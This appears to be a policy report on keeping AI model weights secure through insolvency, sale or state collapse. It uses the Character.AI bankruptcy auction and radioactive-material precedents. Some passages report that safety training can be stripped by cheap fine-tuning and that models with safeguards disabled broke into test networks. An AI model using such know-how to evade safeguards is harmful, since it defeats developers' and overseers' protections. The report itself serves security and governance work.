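# Securing AI model weights when a developer or host state collapses

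## What has to be secured, and who holds it

Chatbots, coding agents and similar AI systems run on neural networks, each defined by a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

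When an AI company fails, or the country hosting its data centres collapses, someone still has to guard the model weights or destroy them, and the people who used to guard them may have left. The worry is greatest for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments faced a somewhat similar problem after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although warheads, unlike model weights, could not be sent over the internet. The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through a programme called Cooperative Threat Reduction.

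### What a holder of the weights can do

Someone who obtains a model's finished weights avoids the high cost of training it. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the model still requires computing power, but RAND priced this at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also requires the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into, though RAND thought an attacker might infer this from the weights themselves.

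Compute means the specialised chips and the data centres around them. To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the chips' memory. A one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means two servers of eight chips. A small company can rent that many, and a thief would need far more only if they wanted to serve millions of customers.

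The developer's safeguards are unlikely to constrain a new holder of the weights for long. Some are outside the model, such as input and output filters, account checks and staff who look for abuse, and a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Others, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, are in the weights, where extra training has taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Whoever holds the weights can undo this with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments on this. In one, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had released for download, for under $200 of compute. In another, Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples.

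Those were fairly weak models by today's standard, and developers have since tried sturdier methods. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say this is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested such filtering on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by whoever has the file. It seems safest to assume that a capable holder can use nearly all of the model's abilities.

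The files are also easy to move. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights), each stored in one byte:

- 10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte
- 1 terabyte = 8 × 10^12 bits
- 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

A link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can therefore transfer the whole model in about 13 minutes, or about 27 minutes at two bytes per parameter. Real links run somewhat below their rated speed, but not by enough to matter. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive.

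RAND considered the large size of weight files an advantage for the defender, because a terabyte leaving the building is easier to notice than a page of text. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the relevant machines to 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte takes more than nine days. This hinders a thief only if someone keeps the limit in place and checks the alarms during that time.

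### Keys, checkpoints, code, chips and staff

Securing the released model would leave much else unsecured, including the encryption keys. A careful developer encrypts its weights, which makes the file useless to anyone without the key. The key is typically 32 bytes, short enough to send in a text message. Keys are therefore the easiest part to carry off, and an inventory that lists every copy of the weights is incomplete without them.

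Training also produces checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved periodically so that a crash does not ruin the run. A late checkpoint can be almost as capable as the final model, and it may date from before the safety training, in which case a thief would have no refusals to remove. Some copies are also kept outside the data centre. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, mentioned that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

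The code and architecture are much smaller than the weights, and more people need to see them. RAND noted that an architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Thiergart made the same point about training methods, where the valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code. Chips are worth seizing even when the weights on them are gone, because the new holder can run another model on them.

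Employees also hold the knowledge of how to make it all work. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the Department of Justice had charged with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* describes the stolen material as more than 100 documents about Google's AI supercomputers and data centres, and does not mention weights. Ding founded a start-up in China while still employed at Google, and told investors that only ten people in the world, including Ding, could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. The claim was a sales pitch, but it indicates how much such knowledge can be worth, and a collapsing company would release dozens or hundreds of people who have it.

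### The custodians

A custodian is any party that physically holds a copy of the weights or the keys to it. This includes the developer. Most developers rent at least some of their compute, so cloud companies also hold copies on their machines, though not always in a form they can read. Licensees may have copies of their own. In a liquidation, a court-supervised trustee also becomes a custodian, and may have no experience running servers.

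Some custodians rely on other companies to secure what they hold. Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers on machines it rents from other cloud providers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that intruders had broken in. On October 23, criminals attacked one of its cloud providers, and the next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Any customer with data on those machines was relying on the security of a cloud provider with which it may have had no contract.

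Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the list of custodians is open-ended. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible, because copies already downloaded remain even if a website takes the file down. RAND therefore saw no value in securing particular copies of a public model.

Open-weight models also affect how long a developer's weights are worth guarding. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this holds, guarding a failed developer's weights keeps their capabilities out of reach for perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model. That is less than one would like, but software makers can fix many flaws in that time. The delay could be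 longer if the developer collapses with a stronger model it never released, because the estimate counts from a model's release date.

### Thefts so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had earlier counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. These were a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible because both models leaked through people to whom the developer had given access. Meta had been sharing its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither developer was in financial trouble at the time.

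No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights has since come to light, as of early December 2026. The nearest case is the intrusion at Fireworks, a hosting company. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that anyone had touched customers' models or datasets. In November it disclosed that the intruders had reached both, including incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a news report from Taiwan. Reaching customers' incomplete weights is far less serious than stealing a frontier model, but it shows that criminals have gained access to weight files.

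Distillation, another kind of copying, is already widespread. A company collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation doesn't transfer any weights, so securing the weight files does not stop it.

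The lack of reported weight thefts may not mean that none have occurred. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never discover the theft, and a company that does discover it has reasons to keep quiet.

### Three kinds of failure

In an **insolvency**, the developer loses its security team because it can no longer pay them, and its cloud provider may suspend its account over unpaid bills. US law has two main procedures for such a company. Under Chapter 11, it keeps operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells itself. Under Chapter 7, it shuts down and a trustee sells its assets to pay its creditors.

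Either way, the creditors gain a claim on the value of the weights, and a buyer may gain the weights themselves, often through a court-approved "Section 363" sale. The process takes weeks or months. The filing freezes most attempts to collect debts, which at least stops a lender from seizing the servers. But a trustee's job is to turn assets into money, and the weights may be the most valuable asset left, so the trustee has a reason to sell them rather than erase them.

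Leading developers carry large financial risks. OpenAI, for example, loses billions of dollars a year. A fast-growing company can run at a loss for years without becoming insolvent, but it depends on investors continuing to fund it.

In a **change of owner**, unlike a collapse, somebody is paying for the company, and the security staff are usually still in place when the deal closes. The buyer gains full rights to the weights that day and can immediately copy them to its own servers. Security is more likely to fail in the following months, as the two companies merge their accounts and passwords, security staff take other jobs, and old copies stay on machines that nobody has listed. A licence can also spread copies without a sale, because the licensee receives the files and the developer keeps them too.

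**Loss of control by the host state**, the country where the weights or chips are located, is the fastest of these and can happen within hours. The developer may be solvent, fully staffed and a continent away, but it loses the protection of the local police, army and courts, and perhaps the site's power supply. Whoever takes the site has the machines, regardless of who legally owns them, and a new government may later pass a law legalising the seizure. The developer then has only the defences it set up beforehand or can still operate remotely.

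One failure can also bring on another. A developer that loses its data centres in a war loses the revenue from them as well.

### Security levels for a company that still exists

Discussions of weight security usually refer to five levels that RAND defined by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. A system at level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking services, and one at level 5 should withstand those services even when the system is their top priority. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level 5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3.

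RAND wrote its measures for AI organisations to carry out themselves, and its study excludes government action and plans for what to do once weights have escaped. Its security levels therefore assume a functioning company with paid staff to install software updates, monitor alarms, renew the guards' contract and cancel the passwords of people who leave. A developer at level 3 would not stay there long after it stopped paying those staff. It would also face more of the insiders level 3 is meant to stop, because staff who have just lost their wages and shares still know the systems, and some of their passwords may still work.

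Such lapses have become more dangerous in 2026 because AI models are now good at finding them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that they would take a person 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

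On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 a run, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

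AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers do not get this performance, but a thief with the weights probably would. The test was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because a setup error gave the models extra access at the start and nobody was defending the network. A bankrupt developer's network might also be undefended.

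## The Character.AI bankruptcy and the sale of its models

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, such as fictional heroes, imitation celebrities and invented friends. Investors once valued its developer, Character Technologies, at more than $1 billion. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware (case No. 26-11603) and set out to sell all its assets, including its model weights.

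Those models were well short of the frontier. But US bankruptcy law has no separate rules for stronger models, so a court handling the collapse of a leading developer would start from the same procedures.

### Losses and an opening bid

About 12 million people used Character.AI each month, typically for two hours a day, according to a Justice Department filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Long sessions on free accounts are expensive for a chatbot company, which pays for compute whenever a model writes a reply. Subscriptions and advertising did not cover Character.AI's costs, and by the time it filed for bankruptcy it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The loss came to only about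 70 cents per user. The company was also defending itself against lawsuits and state investigations over harm to children.

The legal trouble also put off buyers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that only one of the 28 made an offer, and it was unusable. Disney wanted some of the technology but not the app. It offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property, plus some legal claims, and had already paid $7.5 million by mid-October. It also said it would hire most of the staff, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The offer made Disney a stalking horse, an opening bidder whose offer others have to beat.

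### What the filing did

A bankruptcy filing puts everything the company owns, including its model weights, into an "estate", a pool of property that the law reserves for the creditors. In Chapter 11 the managers usually stay in charge as "debtor in possession", which means they now owe the creditors most of the duties a trustee would. This is much better for security than liquidation, because the people who guarded the weights before the filing can keep guarding them as long as the company can pay them.

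The freeze on debt collection, known as the automatic stay, comes from Section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code. It takes effect without a judge's order, and also bars creditors from suing the company or trying to control its property. For example, a cloud company with unpaid bills is not allowed to withhold the weights to force payment, or to delete them to free up disk space. Even if the debtor fails to pay for new use, the cloud company generally has to ask the court before cutting off service. The stay only restrains people who obey US courts, so it doesn't protect the weights from thieves and offers little protection against a foreign creditor with no business in the United States.

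Governments have an exception that lets them use what lawyers call the police power to keep enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky, whose attorney general has accused Character.AI of misusing children's data, could therefore keep seeking an order that changes the company's conduct. It could also win a fine, but would have to wait with the other creditors to collect it.

The same clause of Section 362 also covers inspectors working under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons. Congress evidently did not want a bankrupt chemical company to keep them out. There is no such provision for AI. An agency could use the general exception against an AI developer, but the exception only lets the agency act despite the bankruptcy. The agency still needs some other law that the developer is breaking, and such a law is easier to find for children's privacy than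 for badly guarded weights.

### A buyer one day old

A company in Chapter 11 can carry on its everyday business without court approval, but it needs approval under Section 363 to sell the business itself, after notice to the creditors and usually a hearing. The judge mostly considers whether the company has a sound business reason for the sale, whether it looked properly for other bidders, and whether the buyer acted in good faith. The managers have a duty to get as much value as they can for the creditors.

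These sales attract buyers because they provide clean ownership. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI announced that it would sell or license its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A lender with a claim on the weights would then have to seek repayment from the sale proceeds. This settles who owns the weights but doesn't remove copies that a former employee may have kept. Unless someone gets the sale paused during an appeal, Section 363 generally protects a good-faith buyer even if the appeal succeeds, and by then the buyer of a model could have copied it many times.

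The court approved the bidding rules on November 4, over the states' objections. On November 14, the company filed a schedule of what it would sell apart from Disney's licence. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the contents as the website and apps, all AI models and weights, users' accounts and chats, advertising data, the brand and nine patents. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash for all of this, agreed to take on certain liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if outbid.

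Smirks and Pangs, the opening bidder, had been formed the day before, and Character.AI did not disclose who owned it. Under the bidding rules, its selection would have become final without a hearing if nobody had objected by the evening of November 18, four days after Character.AI announced it. In the week before the auction, Judge Brendan Shannon approved the selection on the condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid. Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

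For more than a week, the leading candidate to own the weights was Octave, a company with no history and no publicly known backer. The backer's name became public only because the judge insisted. Nothing in the case suggests that Octave would be a dangerous owner.

The contract places few obligations on the buyer. Character.AI's template from early November transferred everything "as is" and included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for any buyer, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In the version both sides signed on November 16, Character.AI added promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. Those promises lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules after that, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's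 $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The deal also depends on a court order that moves the chats without anyone's further consent, shields the buyer from claims over past chats, and imposes no obligations that the buyer has not accepted.

Terms like these would matter a great deal in a sale of dangerous weights. If the buyer discovered a year later that one of the seller's engineers had kept a copy, the seller's promises would have expired and the seller would probably be a shell company, so the buyer would have little chance of getting help or money from it. A judge could write a security standard for the buyer into the sale order, but doing so might allow the buyer to back out of the purchase.

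### The privacy ombudsman and the states' objection

One part of bankruptcy law protects people other than creditors whom a sale might hurt. In 2000 a failed online toy shop, Toysmart, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it, and in 2005 Congress wrote rules for such cases. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the judge's approval after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the court on what customers could lose and how to limit the harm.

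Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. Smalley reported that the filing quoted one of the company's own chatbots, which had told a user it would share nothing without permission. Forty attorneys general also asked for an ombudsman. On October 30, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

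By November 18 the case had an ombudsman, Lucy L. Thomson. She is to review any sale involving customer data or "AI-related assets and platform operations" and to report before the company sells anything, according to a press release from North Carolina's attorney general summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). This is the nearest thing in the case to an independent review of what happens to the models, but its purpose is privacy, and the law does not require an ombudsman to judge whether a buyer could protect the model weights from theft.

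The states then objected to the sale itself. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the coalition had 42 attorneys general, and the chat histories for sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

In their November 20 filing, the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. The opinion article *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) defends the request. Deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model has learned from them, and people can sometimes extract pieces of the training data from a finished model. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' interactions.

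The company may be able to work out which models are affected. According to the states, it told the buyer that it had records showing, for each model, where the transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Nearly all of the models could be affected. If the company trained most of them on a mixture of adults' and children's chats, excluding those models would remove much of what the buyer is paying for. The creditors would bear that loss because of claims that are still only allegations. The loss might be smaller than it looks, though, because the buyer could adapt a fresh open-weight model to do the same job.

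Excluding a model from the sale also leaves it on the servers of a company that is about to lose its business and most of its staff. Somebody would still have to delete it. The states cited two cases in which a regulator had made companies delete models.

### Orders to destroy a model

The regulator was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to destroy the models and algorithms it had built from users' biometric information. The FTC also accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. In 2022 WW had to destroy specified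 children's data and any models built with personal information from under-13s.

So a US agency can make a company destroy a trained model, and it could probably do so during a bankruptcy too, under the police-power exception. But the two orders are fairly weak precedents for dangerous weights. Both were about how a company had obtained its data. A developer that trained a model on lawfully acquired text would have broken none of the rules involved, even if the model could help someone build a weapon. Both companies also accepted the orders in settlements while they were still in business, with no creditors in court arguing that the models were worth money.

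The FTC had limited means of checking that the models were gone. Everalbum had to give it a sworn statement that they were, and an honest company will look carefully before signing one. For frontier weights, this would be weak assurance, because a single forgotten backup would preserve them, and in a bankruptcy the employees who knew about the backup may have left.

### The auction and the company's reply

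Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1. It had raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million, and the company valued the whole package at more than $32 million. The runner-up, Immersive Holdings, bid $22.5 million plus other consideration and will become the buyer if the first deal fails (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Disney got its licence for $20 million.

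Details from The News International, Faisal and Harrison Dupré show how the pieces of the company would be divided if the court approves:

| What | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Models and weights, app, brand, adult users' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs |
| 58 server and AI infrastructure contracts | Smirks and Pangs |
| Training and safety code | Disney receives a non-exclusive licence |
| Most of the staff | Disney plans to hire them |
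| Under-18 users' accounts and data | Excluded from the sale to Smirks and Pangs |

The server contracts let the buyer take over the machines that already hold the weights, which is reassuring for security because the buyer may not need to move the files. The division of the staff is more worrying, because the weights go to a company formed in November while most of the people who know how to run and protect them are likely to end up at Disney. The new owner can hire others, but they won't know at first where the old copies are.

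In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company answered its critics by denying that the sale was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the buyer would keep running the platform and that chats would transfer so people could keep using their accounts. It also said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer.

That meets much of the states' objection, though the supposed adults may still include children who gave a false age. It does not cover the AI models, which the company listed among the assets for sale without mentioning an exception for any it had trained on minors' chats.

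The sale still needed court approval in early December. Judge Shannon had scheduled the hearing for December 7 and 8, a few days later than first planned. The company expected to close both deals around December 31, 80 days after it filed.

The hurry is understandable, because at $8 million to $9 million a month the company would lose $21 million to $24 million over those 80 days, almost as much as the winning cash bid. Jones wanted to pause the sale of the data and models until the court could establish how the company had built them, but if losses continued at the same rate, each month of delay would cost about a third of the cash price. A frontier developer would have far larger bills, and its creditors would press even harder for a quick sale.

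### How a frontier case would differ

Character.AI trained its own language models from scratch until 2024, when Google took a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hired the founders, as The Decoder reported at the time. Since then it has largely adapted open-weight models. Someone who stole the adapted models would gain some skill at role-play over a model that anyone can download. The price is consistent with this, since Smirks and Pangs gets the models, the app and the brand for less than half of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The case is therefore good evidence of how the legal process works, but little evidence of whether that process would keep valuable weights safe.

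If the company held frontier weights, it would have to find money for its security staff from the first day of the bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law helps a little, because the costs of preserving the estate, including wages for work done after the filing, rank ahead of most old debts. But the cash often comes from a lender who insists on a strict budget, and a security team brings in no revenue. The managers would need to persuade both the lender and the judge that guarding the weights preserves their value, which shouldn't be hard while a sale is still likely.

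Bidders would then want to examine the model. A frontier developer could let them test it through a hosted interface, as ordinary customers do, and withhold the files until the sale closed. If each serious bidder received a copy to evaluate, the losing bidders would also have copies to secure.

The court would also need to learn the bidders' identities much earlier than it did here. Bidding rules commonly require bidders to show that they have the money. They could also require bidders to show that they already protect their systems at one of RAND's higher security levels, which a day-old company could hardly do unless its backer had a secure site ready. A sale to a foreign buyer might be subject to a federal national security review and export controls, but a sale to a domestic buyer with poor security might be subject to neither.

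Such conditions would probably reduce the number of bidders and the price, and the managers would have to justify that to the creditors. However, the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* allows for "higher or otherwise better offers", a common phrase in these sales, and a company can sometimes choose a lower bid that is more certain to close. The managers could argue that a secure buyer is better because the government is less likely to block the deal. Destroying the weights would be much harder to defend, and the government would probably have to order it or pay for it.

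A judge weighing these arguments would need technical advice. Congress created the role of privacy ombudsman but no equivalent for model security. A bankruptcy judge can still appoint an examiner to investigate a company in Chapter 11, and could choose one who understands weights. The examiner might start with an inventory of every copy, checkpoint and key.

That inventory would be needed at closing. The seller should hand over one set of files and keys and destroy the rest, and someone other than the seller should check that this was done. If the buyer declines to take over a hosting contract, the cloud provider is left with the disks of a customer that will soon no longer exist, and someone has to make sure the provider erases them. It would also help if the security team moved to the new owner along with the weights, for at least a few months.

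The worst outcome would be having no acceptable buyer, which was roughly Character.AI's position in October. A frontier developer in that position might run out of money and end up in Chapter 7, where a trustee would hold weights that were unsafe to sell and expensive to guard. A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, but courts have limited this when the property is dangerous.

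## Radioactive material left behind by failed owners

Governments have dealt for decades with owners of toxic or radioactive material who went bankrupt or walked away. That experience led to the limits on what a US bankruptcy trustee may abandon. One of the worst accidents with unattended material happened in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people.

### A radiotherapy machine in Goiânia

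Around the end of 1985, a private clinic in Goiânia moved to new premises and left behind a radiotherapy machine containing 93 grams of highly radioactive caesium chloride. Ownership of the old clinic's contents was disputed. Most of the building was demolished, but the treatment rooms were left derelict.

The clinic's licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for telling Brazil's nuclear regulator about any significant change, but the regulator never received proper notice. State health authorities were responsible for inspecting clinics, and some did it better than others.

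*The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1988) describes what happened next. In September 1987, two men heard rumours of valuable equipment in the ruin. They removed the part that held the caesium and took it home in a wheelbarrow. One of them punctured the capsule with a screwdriver and sold the pieces to a junkyard. The junkyard's manager saw the powder glowing blue in the dark, invited neighbours to look, and gave away fragments the size of rice grains. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

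Doctors at first blamed the resulting illnesses on bad food or a tropical disease. On September 28, the manager's wife, who suspected the powder, took what was left of it by bus to the public health department. The next morning, a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter, which went off the scale while he was still some distance away, so he assumed it was broken. He returned with a second meter just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

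Four people died, including a six-year-old girl and the woman who had raised the alarm. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, and investigators could account for roughly 86 percent of the radioactivity.

Brazil had a licensing system and two named people in charge of the source, but the regulator depended on the clinic to report the move. The IAEA noted that the reasons for the abandonment were still before the courts. An ownership dispute plausibly gave each side a reason to leave the machine alone. The same could happen to a backup of model weights in a cloud account that two creditors both claim. A former employee of the AI developer would know what was in the account, unlike the men in Goiânia, who did not know what they were taking.

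### Notice, consent and money under US rules

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the licensing of radioactive material. Under 10 CFR 30.34(h), a licensee must notify the NRC in writing immediately after a bankruptcy petition is filed by or against the licensee, an affiliate, or a company that controls it. The notice has to give only the court and the filing date (eCFR, *Terms and conditions of licenses*). According to NRC guidance, trustees and creditors often seize assets without knowing that some are radioactive.

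The same section forbids transferring a licence, even indirectly through a sale of the company, unless the NRC consents in writing. The application must give the new holder's identity and its technical and financial qualifications. Under a similar rule, Smirks and Pangs, the day-old company that won the auction for Character.AI's models, would have had to show that it could look after them.

Under 10 CFR 30.35, licensees with larger quantities of radioactive material must also arrange in advance to pay for clean-up. The eCFR's *Financial assurance and recordkeeping for decommissioning* sets fixed sums of $113,000, $225,000 or $1,125,000 for intermediate quantities. Above those quantities, the licensee must estimate what an independent contractor would charge and update the estimate at least every three years.

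One way to comply is to put cash in a trust outside the company's control before operations start. Another is a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay. If the issuer cancels the bond and the company cannot replace it within 30 days, the issuer must pay the full amount into a trust. The NRC also accepts a company's own guarantee if the company passes a financial test, which seems to offer little protection if that company fails.

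Owners of sealed sources must set money aside for disposal only above high thresholds. For caesium-137, the threshold is about 100,000 curies, some 70 times the strength of the source in Goiânia. A US clinic with the same machine would have had to report a bankruptcy, but would not have had to save for its disposal.

### What a trustee may not abandon

Quanta Resources, a waste oil company, went bankrupt in 1981 with 470,000 gallons of contaminated oil at one site in New York and another in New Jersey. The trustee could not sell the New York site and abandoned it as a burden to the estate. Abandoned property generally goes back to whoever has the right to possess it, which is often the bankrupt company itself. The trustee removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then cleaned up most of the site for about $2.5 million.

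In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". A footnote limits this rule to laws that protect against "imminent and identifiable harm" and excludes speculative future violations. The Court did not decide whether New York could recover its cleanup costs from the estate ahead of other creditors.

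The four dissenters thought that warning the authorities would nearly always be enough, because the authorities could then guard the site. They would have made an exception for emergencies that only the trustee could prevent, such as when a trustee abandons dynamite on a furnace in a schoolhouse basement.

A year before *Midlantic*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), which involved an owner who had ignored a cleanup order. William Kovacs ran a company with a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio, and agreed in 1979 to remove the waste. When he did not, Ohio had a court put a receiver in charge of the site and his assets, and Kovacs then filed for bankruptcy.

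The justices unanimously held that bankruptcy could cancel Kovacs's duty to clean up the site. He could no longer do the work himself because a receiver controlled the site, and Ohio wanted only money from him, so the duty had become a debt. The ruling was narrow, and anyone who holds such a site must still obey environmental law. Bankruptcy also does not cancel an order to stop polluting. Unlike Kovacs, a company in Chapter 7 does not have its debts discharged, but it usually has nothing left to pay them with.

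### A $6.5 million bond and a $1.16 billion clean-up

Even a licensee that has set money aside can leave taxpayers most of the cleanup bill. The Atlas Corporation bought a uranium mill beside the Colorado River in Moab, Utah, in 1962 and ran it until 1984. It left about 16 million tons of radioactive milling waste, called tailings, and contaminated soil in an unlined pond, according to a history by Grand County.

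The NRC saw the risk of bankruptcy early. In 1994, Joseph Holonich of the NRC wrote to Utah that the staff were adding a standby trust to Atlas's licence so that the bond money would be available if the company defaulted. But the bond was only $6.5 million. According to a later letter in the NRC's files, that amount was accepted as adequate and would stay the same until the NRC approved a clean-up plan that Atlas had submitted in 1996.

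Atlas declared bankruptcy in 1998 and asked to abandon its uranium mill site in Moab, Utah, according to the watchdog group POGO's *NRC Sells Environment Down River*. By March 1999, only $9 million to $11 million was available to stabilise the tailings pile where it stood, which was estimated to cost $16 million to $19 million. That month, Atlas announced an agreement in principle that would free it from all future liability, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Decommissioning of Moab, Utah, Uranium Mill Tailings*.

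The NRC could not legally own a site it regulated, so it appointed a private trustee to hold the licence and spend the available money. Congress then gave the job to the Department of Energy, which took title in 2001. The department chose to move the uranium tailings pile away from the river and expects to finish by 2029. The estimates below come from WISE International's *U.S. Fate of MOAB uranium mill tailings pile still undetermined*, except the last, which comes from GAO, Congress's auditor.

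| Year and estimator | Cover the pile on site | Move the pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, Atlas | $3.3 million | – |
| 1996, Atlas | $13–16 million | – |
| 1998, Atlas | $22 million | – |
| 2001, Department of Energy | $114 million | $364 million |
| 2026, GAO | – | $1.16 billion |

The bond would pay about 0.6 percent of the final cost, and federal taxpayers are paying nearly all the rest. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the bond was meant for covering the pile, not moving it. But by the 2001 estimate, even covering it would have cost more than 17 times the bond.

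Regulators can also struggle to collect the money. In 1999 the NRC exempted another licensee, Safety Light Corporation, from the usual funding rules on condition that it paid into a trust on a fixed schedule, according to the NRC's *EA-04-148*. Safety Light missed payments, which the NRC found wilful, and the NRC ordered its licences suspended. Suspension is a strong penalty, but it also cuts off income that a company could use to pay.

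### The same rules applied to weights

A rule for weights could require every custodian of a frontier model to alert a named agency when it files for bankruptcy. This would add little for a leading developer, whose filing would be in the news within minutes. It would help more with a small cloud company or licensee that had a copy few outsiders knew about.

The notice would need to list the models, every known copy and the people with the keys, which is more than the NRC's notice contains. The NRC already has a licence on file that describes what the company may hold and where. No authority licenses the possession of weights, so an AI agency that received only a court's name and a date would not know what to look for.

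Requiring consent to transfer would probably be more useful for weights than it is for radioactive waste, because hardly anyone wants to buy a tailings pile, while good weights would attract many bidders, including some that could not protect them.

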